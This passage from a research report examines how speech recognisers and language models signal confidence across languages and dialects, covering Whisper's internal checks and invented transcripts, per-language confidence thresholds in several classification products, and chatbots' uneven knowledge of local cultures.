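MMS mostly labelled the speech as the speaker's first language, or as a language related to it or in contact with it. For example, it labelled some Hindi-accented English as Punjabi or Telugu, and some Spanish-accented English as Catalan. Supporting more languages doesn't solve the problem, because it also adds related and neighbouring languages that the identifier can select by mistake. Whisper's confidence fell as accents became stronger, from a typical token probability of 41% for native English.

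A wrong dialect label doesn't always make the transcript much worse. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) tested a recogniser for several Arabic dialects with and without the correct dialect label. The system often misidentified short Saudi clips, and longer clips did not reliably fix this. The correct label reduced errors on average, but for Saudi Arabic the difference was only 0.19 percentage points.

Misidentifying a language can also damage models later trained on the mislabelled speech. Whisper's training data seemed to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish. When Radford and colleagues looked into Whisper's poor translations from Welsh, they found that most of these recordings were in English and that an automatic identifier had labelled them as Welsh.

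A language identifier can be designed to reject every language on its list. Eyceoz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Open-Set Spoken Language Identification and the CU MultiLang Dataset*, built one that does this when the top language's probability falls below a threshold. It correctly identified 91.8% of clips in the languages it had learned. But an unlisted language that resembles a listed one can still score high.

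Other products don't offer the language. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) lists speakers of Wolof, Igbo and Haitian Creole among those who may face this. It objects that error rates ignore such exclusion, because there is no transcript to score. These speakers get no service, but they know that the system has failed, whereas someone whose speech is transcribed as fluent text in a neighbouring language may not realise it.

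### Whisper's internal checks

Whisper's software calculates three signals that could reveal a bad transcript. The thresholds are those that Radford and colleagues used for long recordings.

| Signal | Threshold | Response | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the tokens | Below −1 | Try again with more randomness | A few wrong words among many likely ones |
| Compression ratio | Above 2.4 | Try again with more randomness | Invented text that doesn't repeat itself |
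| No-speech probability | Above 0.6, with an average log-probability below −1 | Treat the piece as silent | Likely-sounding text written over noise |

An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 95% and one with 10%. The average is (9 × ln 0.95 + ln 0.10) / 10 = −0.28, well above the threshold of −1. The check would not trigger a second attempt, even if the doubtful token were the difference between "can" and "can't". That token would need a probability below about 0.007% to trigger one.

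The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after standard compression. Repeated phrases compress well, so a high ratio suggests that the decoder is stuck in a loop, but an invented sentence with normal variety in its wording passes this check. The no-speech check also depends on the log-probability, so a stock phrase such as "Thank you for watching" can pass if the decoder gives it a high probability.

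In the first attempt, the decoder favours the most probable text. Each further attempt allows less likely tokens, up to a fixed limit. Radford and colleagues describe no step that marks the final text as doubtful, so a failed check leads to another transcript rather than to abstention. Retrying could even harm speakers with an unfamiliar accent, because the software will discard a correct transcript with an average log probability of −1.1 and try again with more randomness.

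Radford and colleagues added their rules one at a time and measured accuracy on seven collections of long recordings. Adding the retry rule changed none of the reported error rates, including the 20.0% for interviews in African American English. The no-speech check reduced the average error rate across the collections from 10.6% to 10.2%.

### Confidence in individual words

Many recognisers also give each word a confidence score, which an editor could use to decide what to check. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine systems on 90 English recordings. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate errors from correct words, was between 0.68 and 0.87. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance, the scores missed between 36%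 and 64% of the errors. About half of the words they flagged had been transcribed correctly.

These figures leave out 7,489 words that the systems skipped. A skipped word has no confidence score.

Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 German speakers to correct transcripts while listening to the recording once. They removed 47% of the errors without underlining, 48% when the software underlined the least certain words, and 45% when it underlined more words. Underlining drew people to the marked words but did not improve the result.

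The study doesn't compare dialect speakers with others, and a limited search found no study that tests whether word confidence ranks wrong words below correct ones equally well for both groups. Liang and colleagues measured Whisper large-v2's average confidence in 20 languages, from German, with 13,344 hours of training data, to Basque, with 21. Average confidence was lower in languages with less data, as it was for stronger accents in English, but this doesn't show that the wrong words get the lowest scores. Liang and colleagues also told Whisper which language to expect and left out languages with error rates above 60%, so they did not test the worst cases.

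Two other findings suggest that confidence scores are probably worse at ranking correct words above wrong ones for dialect speakers. Kuhn and colleagues conclude from earlier research that these scores become less reliable as transcripts become less accurate. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) shows how much matching data can help. On recordings by volunteers, the model's raw word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79 and a calibration error of 24 percentage points. A separate confidence estimator, trained on labelled recordings from the same collection, reached 0.89 and 2 points, but such recordings are least likely to exist for poorly documented dialects.

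Even if confidence scores separated wrong words from right ones equally well for all speakers, dialect speakers would be left with more hidden errors. Suppose a recogniser gets 50 words wrong in a 1,000-word statement by a standard speaker and 200 wrong in one by a dialect speaker. If the scores flag half the errors in each, 25 remain unmarked in the first and 100 in the second.

*Advancing African-Accented Speech Recognition* (2023) measures a model's uncertainty about accented speech with Monte Carlo dropout, which Jones and colleagues also tried, and uses it to choose recordings for further training. This may improve later models, but it doesn't warn anyone that a transcript may be wrong.

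### Invented passages

A recogniser can also add whole sentences that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used Whisper in 2023 to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of American English twice each. The 437 speakers included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. The researchers looked for added text that changed between the two runs, then checked the results by hand.

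Whisper's transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%) contained invented text. One speaker mentioned only bread and peanut butter, but Whisper added recipe instructions, which were different in each run. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up names or illnesses, or a false claim of authority. The true rate of invention was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

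The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses are a likely reason, as 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. But pauses explain only part of the risk, because the study's statistical model implies that raising the silent share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of an invention by about 28%, if everything else stays the same. The model showed no clear difference for African American speakers, but only 27 took part, so the study is weak evidence about dialect.

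When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of them. Competing systems invented none on the same recordings, but the comparison favours the competitors because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper failed.

Later measurements show that other recognisers also invent text, and do so more often for dialect. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) tested four recent systems on standard Mandarin and Chinese dialects. Invented text appeared in 0.02% to 0.05% of the Mandarin recordings and 0.12% to 0.23% of the dialect ones. Each system's dialect rate was 4 to 12 times its Mandarin rate. These rates are low, but a service that transcribed a million dialect clips would produce 1,200 to 2,300 transcripts containing invented text.

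Most research on why models invent text uses recordings without speech, because any text transcribed from them must be invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examined how the type and length of a sound affect the result. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the earlier study found that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings, often stock phrases from subtitles. The researchers listed the most common phrases so that software could remove them. This method can't remove invented phrases that aren't on the list, and it could delete a "thank you" that somebody really said.

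Whisper's internal activity gives a better warning of invented text than its transcript does. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could use activity in Whisper's encoder to detect when the model would invent text. Without adjustment, Whisper large-v3 invented text for 87% of recordings that contained no speech. Adjusting the encoder's activity reduced this to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) modified a few of the decoder's components and reduced such inventions by more than 80%. Neither result shows that the same signals would reveal a misheard dialect word, because the recording then contains real speech and only part of the text is wrong.

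Such fixes also don't reach every product. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, OpenAI's Whisper-1 service still produced text for every clip that contained no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that models trained on Whisper's transcripts, such as Distil-Whisper, can inherit its faults. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

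### Medical notes, courts and asylum interviews

Hospitals already use such software. Schellmann (2024), reporting with The Associated Press, described Whisper's invented passages and its use in medical settings. A doctor who reads a note days later may be unable to tell whether the patient mentioned a medicine. Koenecke and colleagues say invented passages could lead to false lists of prescribed drugs, though they did not study patients' records.

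They also mention the surveillance of prisoners' phone calls, where an invented threat could count against a prisoner, and the automatic scoring of job interviews, where a garbled answer could lead to an applicant's rejection. They argue that an employer in the United States that relies on biased transcripts may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Act would more clearly help applicants with aphasia than applicants who speak a dialect, because a dialect is not a disability.

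Both of Koenecke's studies describe a risk for courts but document no actual case. Neither examines asylum interviews, but officials there often compare an applicant's statements for consistency, so a substituted word could look like a contradiction. An applicant who speaks Ahwazi Arabic might have to correct a transcript in standard Arabic, or might never see the transcript.

*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) examines African Americans' everyday experiences with voice technology and reports that recognition errors made participants feel like outsiders.

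Ghahroodi and colleagues prepared their Arabic test by having software produce a draft, the speaker correct it, and another native speaker of the dialect review the result. This method would suit a court or an immigration office better than a confidence threshold, because it catches fluent errors without relying on the recogniser to flag them. But it takes time, and the office may struggle to find a reviewer for a rare dialect.

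## One confidence threshold applied to 51 languages

A company might use a model to sort customers' written messages, letting it act alone only when its confidence is at least 0.9 and sending the rest to staff. If the messages are in many languages, the simplest arrangement is to use the same threshold for all of them.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on three commercial products: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. Each takes a multiple-choice question about a message and returns a probability for every option. The messages came from MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a digital assistant in English, with translations into 50 other languages. The products had to identify the purpose of each request from 59 options, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The question and the options stayed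 in English, as they would if a developer wrote them once for all users.

The OpenAI model correctly classified the request "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the date or time, with a probability of 98% in English, 52% in Swahili ("hey siri saa ngapi") and 30% in Javanese ("heh siri jam pira"). With a threshold of 90%, the English speaker gets an immediate answer, while the Swahili and Javanese requests go to a person even though the model classified them correctly.

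### Coverage in English and in the other languages

Yao and colleagues fixed the sample of 1,000 requests, the products, the threshold and the main measure in a written plan before sending any of the main study's requests. This kept them from later picking the comparison with the largest gap. Most of their tests of explanations and remedies were not in the plan, so those results are more tentative.

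The main measure, the paired gap, uses only requests that a product answers correctly in both English and the other language. For language L with n such requests, it is

gap(L) = (1/n) Σ [H_English(u) − H_L(u)],

where H is 1 if that version of request u clears the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If a product gets 600 requests right in both languages, and 450 of the English versions but only 300 of the Swahili ones clear the threshold, the gap is 25 percentage points. The final figure is the average over the 50 other languages.

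| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paired gap | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Lowest coverage | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |

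English did better in all 150 comparisons, with a paired gap ranging from about 2 points for Russian on each product to 39 points for Tamil on Microsoft's. Coverage was also lower in every other language than in English, and for 44 to 47 of the 50 the difference was too large to put down to chance.

Scarce data seems to explain part of this. In a smaller test of the OpenAI model, Yao and colleagues grouped the languages by a published rating of how much data and software each has. Coverage was on average 17 points below English in the lowest group and 8 points below in the highest, though the gap did not shrink steadily in between. Coverage also varied by product. For Tamil, it was 33% on Microsoft's and 66% on Perplexity's.

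### Right answers sent to a person

The share of requests that a product gets right but withholds follows from three familiar quantities:

right but withheld = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error).

With the OpenAI model, right answers go to a person in 22% of English requests (78% − 59% × 0.949), 32% of Swahili requests and 39% of Javanese requests. Out of 1,000 Javanese requests, about 390 right answers go to a person and 22 wrong ones get through, compared with about 220 and 30 in English. On these requests, the threshold harms Javanese speakers mainly by deferring right answers, rather than by letting confident errors through.

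A check of the model's calibration would not have revealed this. Its calibration error in every language was within 1.8 percentage points of the figure for English, and the researchers' test found no significant difference. Confidence was lower in Javanese than in English, but so was accuracy. In both languages, just over half of the withheld answers were right, but many more answers were withheld in Javanese.

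A hypothetical model with perfect calibration shows how this can happen. In both English and Javanese, 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, as are 55% of those it gives with 55% confidence. In English, it assigns 95% confidence to 600 of 1,000 answers and 55% to the rest. In Javanese, it assigns 95% to only 300 of 1,000 and 55% to the rest. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept 570 of the 790 right answers in English (72%) but 285 of the 670 in Javanese (43%). The real figures for the OpenAI model were 72% and about 39%.

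Calibration was detectably worse than in English in one language for the Microsoft product and in six for the Perplexity product. Calibration still did not reveal most of the differences in coverage.

### Confident errors in a second task

Yao and colleagues also gave the OpenAI model 300 pairs of sentences in each of 15 languages from a collection called XNLI. The task was the same as in MultiNLI, one of the collections that Jones and colleagues used. Here the lower confidence did not prevent errors:

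| Language | Accuracy without a threshold | Coverage at 0.9 | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 68% | 11% |
| German | 76% | 61% | 17% |
| Swahili | 65% | 56% | 28% |
| Urdu | 64% | 47% | 29% |

Urdu speakers would get fewer automatic answers, and more of those answers would be wrong. A calibration check would have helped this time, because it showed a difference from English in 10 of the 14 other languages. Answering the same share of cases in every language would not have solved the problem. When the model answered only the half it was most confident about, 8% of its answers were wrong in English and 29% in Urdu.

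The two tasks may differ because a model can often guess what a request is for from a few recognisable words, such as "siri" and the word for an hour. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a single small word, and a model that misreads it may be no less confident. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results mean that a company can't infer from one task which kind of harm its threshold will cause in another.

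### Whether the lower confidence is justified

A product that is less accurate in Javanese ought to be less confident in it. Accuracy can differ greatly between languages. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a product of the same kind from TypeSafe AI, on reading questions with four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Jev was right 97.2% of the time in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. If it were as confident in Fulfulde as it is in English, most of its confident answers in Fulfulde would be wrong.

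There is evidence that Jev lowers its confidence by about the right amount. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) gave it the same sentences in Indonesian and in regional languages of Indonesia, and asked which sentiment or emotion each expressed. Calibration error was 3.6 and 2.0 percentage points lower in the regional languages on two sets of sentences, with no clear difference on the third. The researchers had predicted it would be higher.

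The same study reported that Jev's confidence scores were worse at ranking errors in the regional languages than in Indonesian. Fadli and colleagues sorted the answers from most to least confident, calculated the error rate among the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and averaged these rates. The average was 4 to 9 percentage points higher in the regional languages. However, it also rises when a model makes more mistakes, even if the ranking is equally good. If ten answers include one error and it comes last, the average is 1%. With three errors, all last, it is 6.5%, although the ranking is perfect both times. The results therefore don't show how much of the increase comes from ranking and how much from accuracy. Either way, reaching a low error rate generally means withholding more answers in the regional languages.

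Yao and colleagues tried to separate confidence from accuracy by recalculating coverage as if 75% of answers were right in every language. English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points on average. The lower confidence in other languages may still have been justified, because the calculation keeps each language's own rate at which right answers clear the threshold. For the perfectly calibrated model above, the same calculation gives coverage of 58% in English and 33% in Javanese.

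Translating the question gave better evidence that some of the low confidence is unwarranted. When the researchers translated the question and the descriptions of the 59 purposes into the language of each request, the OpenAI model's coverage of Japanese fell from 56% to 27%, while its accuracy stayed at 84%. In Simplified Chinese, too, the model became less confident without becoming less accurate. Coverage rose in some other languages, including Urdu and Amharic, but the average paired gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points. The other two products hardly changed. A developer who translates the question to help users could therefore make the service worse for some of them.

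#### Requests first written in African languages

Every non-English request in MASSIVE is a translation, so awkward wording might have lowered the products' confidence. To test this, the researchers used 622 requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages and people then translated into English. If awkward translation were the main cause, the English versions should do worse than the originals.

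| Product | Coverage, original → English | Accuracy, original → English | Paired gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 41% → 75% | 67% → 86% | 28.5 points |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 33% → 80% | 53% → 88% | 33.4 points |
| Perplexity Decider | 48% → 84% | 69% → 89% | 25.0 points |

The English versions did much better, so awkward translation can't be the main explanation. But the products were also far less accurate on the originals, which means much of the lower confidence was appropriate. Each language had only 31 to 40 requests, too few to compare the African languages with each other.

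#### Equal error rates

If lower confidence only reflects lower accuracy, a company could give each language its own threshold and aim for the same error rate everywhere. Yao and colleagues chose thresholds for a selective error of 5% on half of the main study's requests and tested them on the other half, repeating this 200 times. Average selective error in the test halves was 5.1% to 5.2%. Coverage remained unequal:

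| Product | English | Average of the other 50 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 58% | 41% | 10% (Javanese) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 81% | 63% | 29% (Burmese) |
| Perplexity Decider | 87% | 68% | 40% (Khmer) |

Each language now has its own threshold, chosen to give the same error rate, so a poorly placed threshold can't explain these gaps. The products either make more errors in the other languages or are worse at giving those errors low confidence, so they can release fewer answers at that error rate. With the OpenAI model, coverage for Javanese speakers was 27% at the shared threshold, with a selective error of 8.1%. Lowering that error to 5% cuts coverage to about 10%.

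### Translation and second models

A company can also translate each request into English before it reaches the product. Yao and colleagues did this for all 50,000 non-English requests in the main study, using OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, and kept the threshold at 0.9. The average paired gap fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. On the OpenAI model, coverage rose from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese, close to the 59% in English. With translation, Khmer had the lowest coverage on all three products, at 45% to 60%.

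Since MASSIVE's requests were translated from English, translating one back might recover the original sentence. This happened in 18% of cases, but excluding them hardly changed the result. Translation also helped with requests that had never existed in English. For 640 requests by native speakers in each of five African languages, it raised the Microsoft product's average coverage from 43% to 81% and its accuracy from 70% to 92%.

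Part of the gain came with more errors. On the OpenAI model, selective error in Swahili rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. When the researchers again set each language's threshold to give 5% selective error, coverage in English was still 6.7 to 13.7 points higher than in the average language, down from 17.3 to 18.9 before translation. Coverage in the other languages clearly improved, by 11 points on the Microsoft product and 8 on the Perplexity product, but the change on the OpenAI model could be due to chance.

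Translation helps only if the translator knows the language well. Fadli and colleagues translated regional sentences into Indonesian with a small, 600-million-parameter version of the NLLB translation model, and Jev's accuracy fell in 6 of 13 cases. For Buginese, Jev's weakest language, accuracy rose by 11.7 points, compared with 37.2 points when a human wrote the Indonesian version. NLLB's translations were also worst for Buginese, so the speakers who most need translation may get the poorest ones.

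Another option is to send the withheld cases to a second model. Fadli and colleagues passed the least confident 30% of Jev's answers on emotions to IndoBERT, an Indonesian language model they had trained on labelled sentences in each regional language. Together, the models had an F1 score of 0.676, compared with 0.629 for Jev alone and 0.647 for IndoBERT alone. Combining them helped because they made different mistakes. Larger general models also did better than Jev. Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 score of 0.89 on one set of sentences where Jev scored 0.78, but it cost several hundred times as much per answer.

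Training a classifier on every language can make service more even across languages but reduce accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested an older, openly available model trained on MASSIVE's labelled requests in all its languages. Its paired gap was only 1.8 points and it answered 91% of the English requests, but its selective error reached 13.9% in Khmer.

### Separate thresholds and the labels they need

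Where a shared threshold lets through too many errors, separate thresholds can reduce them considerably. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) describes a simple classifier that runs on an ordinary computer and sorts news in 16 African languages into seven topics. It uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible topics for each article. If the set held exactly one topic, the system assigned it, and otherwise the article went to a person. The target was for the set to include the correct topic for at least 90% of articles, so no more than 10% of all articles should automatically get a wrong label.

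With one threshold for all languages, set coverage was 90.2% overall but 77.5% in Somali. These are the consequences for 1,000 Somali articles:

| | Shared threshold | Somali threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 95 | 429 |
| Labelled automatically and right | 719 | 539 |
| Labelled automatically and wrong | 186 | 32 |

The separate threshold removes 154 wrong labels and 180 right ones. A newsroom that relies on the labels would probably accept that trade-off, but it would need people who read Somali to check more than four in ten Somali articles. For Nigerian Pidgin, fewer than one in twelve articles would need checking.

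How much human review is needed also depends on the task. Vangala and Navya had to send fewer than 5% of Amharic news articles to a person, but 84.7% of Amharic tweets in a sentiment task. The guarantee is weak at that level because it allows wrong labels on 10% of all tweets. The system labels only 15.3% of them, so nearly two-thirds of its labels could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The 5% target that Yao and colleagues used is stricter because it applies only to the answers a product gives.

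The tweets also included two languages absent from the classifier's training data, Oromo and Tigrinya. Its confidence was usually too low to pass the shared threshold, but it still labelled 9.3% of the Oromo tweets and 16.8% of the Tigrinya ones. Only about a third of those labels were right, no better than guessing among three options. Separate thresholds withheld the answer for at least 95% of the tweets in both languages, which prevents most of the errors but makes the system almost useless to speakers of these languages.

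Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. Set coverage typically varied by about 3 percentage points from one random sample to another with 100 examples, and by about 2 with 200. The examples must also resemble the messages the system will receive. When the researchers chose thresholds using one official portion of the tweets and tested them on another, set coverage in Moroccan Arabic was 79.8%, compared with 90% when they divided the same tweets at random.

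Controlling selective error takes more labels. In Yao and colleagues' tests, thresholds chosen to give 5% selective error exceeded that limit on new requests about half the time, even with 500 labels. This is expected because the method picks the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the labelled examples, so a company that wants assurance needs to add a margin of safety.

The researchers therefore also tried certifying thresholds with a statistical test. It starts at a threshold of 0.99 and counts the errors among the labelled requests that reach it. The threshold passes if a true error rate of 5% would produce so few errors at most 10% of the time. The test then moves to 0.98, and so on, until a threshold fails. Even with no errors, the first step needs 45 requests, because 0.95 to the power of 45 is just under 10%. If only one request in ten reaches a confidence of 0.99, finding 45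 takes about 450 labels. Languages in which a product rarely reaches high confidence therefore need the most labels.

The table shows how often this procedure certified any threshold, across all languages and 200 random samples:

| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
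| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Providing 500 labels for each of 51 languages would take 25,500 labels, and a new task would need a new set. On the Perplexity product, 500 labels were enough to certify a threshold for English in every sample, but for Khmer in only 12% of samples. If a language without a certified threshold counts as having no automatic answers, the product's coverage was 78% in English and averaged 46% across the other languages.

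### Equal errors or equal service

Setting a separate threshold for each language can equalise errors but widen the gap in automatic answers. When Yao and colleagues applied Vangala and Navya's method to the OpenAI model, average set coverage reached its target in every language. But the gap in automatic answers between English and the lowest language grew from 30 to 51 percentage points, partly because the product rounds its probabilities to two decimals. With a different way of building the sets, the gap grew only from 30 to 35 points.

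Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* why such conflicts occur. Suppose a classifier's first choice of topic is right for 90% of English articles but only 70% of Somali ones, and one of its first two choices is right for 90% of Somali articles. Set coverage is 90% in both languages if each English set has one topic and each Somali set has two. If every set has one topic, set coverage in Somali drops to 70%. If a person has to review every set with two topics, equal set coverage means that every Somali article has to wait for review.

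Gao and colleagues prove that the conflict is general, under mild conditions on how the scores behave. When two groups need sets of different average sizes to reach the same set coverage, using any common average size between the two puts one group's coverage above the target and the other's below it. They also prove that, with a shared threshold, the excess coverage in some groups exactly offsets the shortfall in others when groups are weighted by size. Average coverage can therefore match the target while a small group falls far short, as with the rare plant species.

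The conflict is sometimes small. Gao and colleagues found that, for ten genres of English text, a shared threshold typically missed the target by 1.5 percentage points, and separate thresholds changed the average set size by only about 0.05 labels. Differences between languages can be many times greater, as the Somali figures show.

Their proof doesn't settle which kind of equality is fairer, and they don't recommend one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports trials in which people made decisions with the help of such sets. Equalising set coverage made the outcomes more unfair, so the paper recommends sets of equal size, or an equal share of sets with a single label. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) also links fairer outcomes with equal set sizes. In both papers the sets help someone make a decision, but a Javanese speaker whose request is withheld never sees the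 set. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) is closer to this situation, because it treats a set with several labels as a case for human review.

One argument for a shared threshold of 0.9 is that it treats every request alike. If a product is well calibrated, the threshold sets the same minimum chance of being right for Javanese answers as for English ones. Lowering it for Javanese would also expose those speakers to more errors. To answer 59% of Javanese requests, as it does in English, the OpenAI model would have to give about 320 more answers per 1,000 requests. If these were no better than the average withheld answer, the error rate among its answers would rise from 8% to about 29%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the added answers would be the most confident of those now withheld.

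The objection is that Javanese speakers, through no fault of their own, get less than half the automatic service that English speakers get, and that setting the same error target for every language reduces it further. Equal coverage alone would still be a poor goal. Yao and colleagues tested a small open model that answered between 71% and 83% of the XNLI questions in every language, but up to 34% of those answers were wrong.

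How much either harm matters depends on the task and on what happens to a withheld request. Misunderstanding a request to play music does little harm, so a lower threshold for Javanese would be reasonable there. For messages to a health service, a wrong answer may be much worse than a delay. If a Javanese-speaking employee replies within minutes, a withheld request may be handled better than one answered automatically. If nobody on the staff reads Javanese, the request may wait for days or go through a translator anyway. Yao and colleagues measured how often requests were withheld, but not how long people waited or whether they eventually got a correct answer.

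## Chatbots answering in, and about, poorly documented languages

The products Yao and colleagues tested chose from fixed options, but a chatbot generates its own answer. That answer can include a hedge, a clarifying question or the words "I don't know", but it can also include an invented name or date in a fluent sentence. To withhold doubtful answers, a developer first has to derive a confidence score from the text or the model's internal activity.

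### Unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar subjects

A question can be unfamiliar to a chatbot because of its language or its subject. Someone might ask in Buginese, a language of Sulawesi in Indonesia, why the sky is blue. The chatbot's training data contains the answer many times in English but includes little Buginese. A tourist might ask in English what gift to bring to a Buginese wedding. The wording is familiar, but the training data may hardly cover the answer. *MlingConf* (2024), a study of confidence in several languages, similarly distinguishes "language-agnostic" from "language-specific" questions.

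Translating a question into English can help a chatbot answer it if the subject is general knowledge, but probably not if it is local culture. In *MultiNRC* (2025), a test of reasoning in several languages, translation into English improved results on mathematics but made almost no difference on average to results on questions about culture. The paper suggests that this cultural knowledge was rare in the models' training data in any language. Translation worked well for the requests Yao and colleagues tested, such as setting an alarm, partly because they mean the same in Javanese and English.

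The most recent evidence on unfamiliar subjects is *MSQA*'s results from July 2026. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions about local history, customs, beliefs and language, each with one short answer, and 21 models answered them in the original language. None of the 11 languages, which include Thai, Malay and Korean, is very scarce online, so most errors probably reflect missing local knowledge rather than trouble with the language.

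| Model | Right | No clear answer | Wrong | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

GPT-5.5 nearly always answered and was wrong on 43% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong half as often but also gave fewer right answers. Assuming it could answer the same questions correctly as Claude Opus 4.6, declining to answer more often removed 12.4 percentage points of wrong answers and 8.6 of right ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed 8.7 points of wrong answers and 12.3 of right ones. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have withheld a disproportionate share of wrong answers, although the comparison would be off if the two versions differ in what they can answer.

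MSQA's main score still ranks GPT-5.5 (55.6) above Claude Opus 4.7 (49.0). This score is the harmonic mean of the first and last columns, or twice the number of right answers divided by the combined number of questions and attempts. An extra guess raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current score, or about 25% for Claude Opus 4.7. A tourist who could ask a local instead would probably prefer no answer to one with a 25% chance of being right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) cites a more general argument that tests which give no credit for abstaining encourage models to guess.

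The error rates are higher than they would be on typical questions about local culture, because the team tested candidate questions on three models and reviewed those the models often got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, also graded the answers. All of these models now have successors, and a limited search found no comparable test of the newest ones in languages with very little text.

A model can also have the relevant fact and fail to use it. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (October 2026) examines what two models write about peoples who live on both sides of a border. In one example, a model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, but when separately asked to describe that culture, it denied any connection across the border. Checking the model's confidence in the fact would not have flagged the misleading description. Across all the communities, descriptions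 averaged 8.50 points out of 12 when the model had confirmed the underlying fact and 8.35 when it had not, which is no clear difference. In four cases, both models answered the direct question correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese.

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two small models from before 2026, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B, that knew a taboo when asked about it but violated it when an English question raised it only indirectly. A tourist who asks for wedding gift ideas might therefore get a list that includes an offensive one, even though the model would have recognised the offence if asked about it. Models were more cautious when the culture was distant from the language of the question, so they seem to respond to unfamiliarity, but they still committed many violations.

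### Extracting doubt from a free answer

The signal that takes the least computation comes from the token probabilities. A developer can multiply them or average them, and the choice matters in a rare language. Suppose an English answer has four tokens with a probability of 80% each. Their product is 41%. The software that divides text into tokens splits text in unfamiliar languages into smaller pieces, so the same answer in Buginese might have ten tokens. If each still has a probability of 80%, the average stays at 80% but the product falls to 11%, only because the answer has more tokens.

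*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that the total surprise of a text (the sum of the negative logarithms of its token probabilities) varied by a factor of 2.6 across 23 languages, while the surprise per token was nearly the same. The same content has a higher total surprise in a less familiar language, but it is also split into more tokens. A threshold on the average token probability could therefore fail to detect that a language is unfamiliar.

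Checking agreement across samples takes more computing because the model must answer the same question several times. The developer groups the answers by meaning and calculates the semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If six of ten answers give one date, three give another and one gives a third, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten agree, it is 0. *MSQA* reports that models asked its cultural questions repeatedly were sometimes right but inconsistent, so disagreement should reveal at least some gaps in local knowledge.

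Measuring a model's stated confidence requires only one answer, whereas semantic entropy requires several. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1-32B regularly overstated its confidence when it gave an answer and then a confidence score, while semantic entropy remained reliable. Making the model reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more reliable, even on simple factual questions. They attribute this to the model exploring several possible answers as it reasons, much as repeated sampling does.

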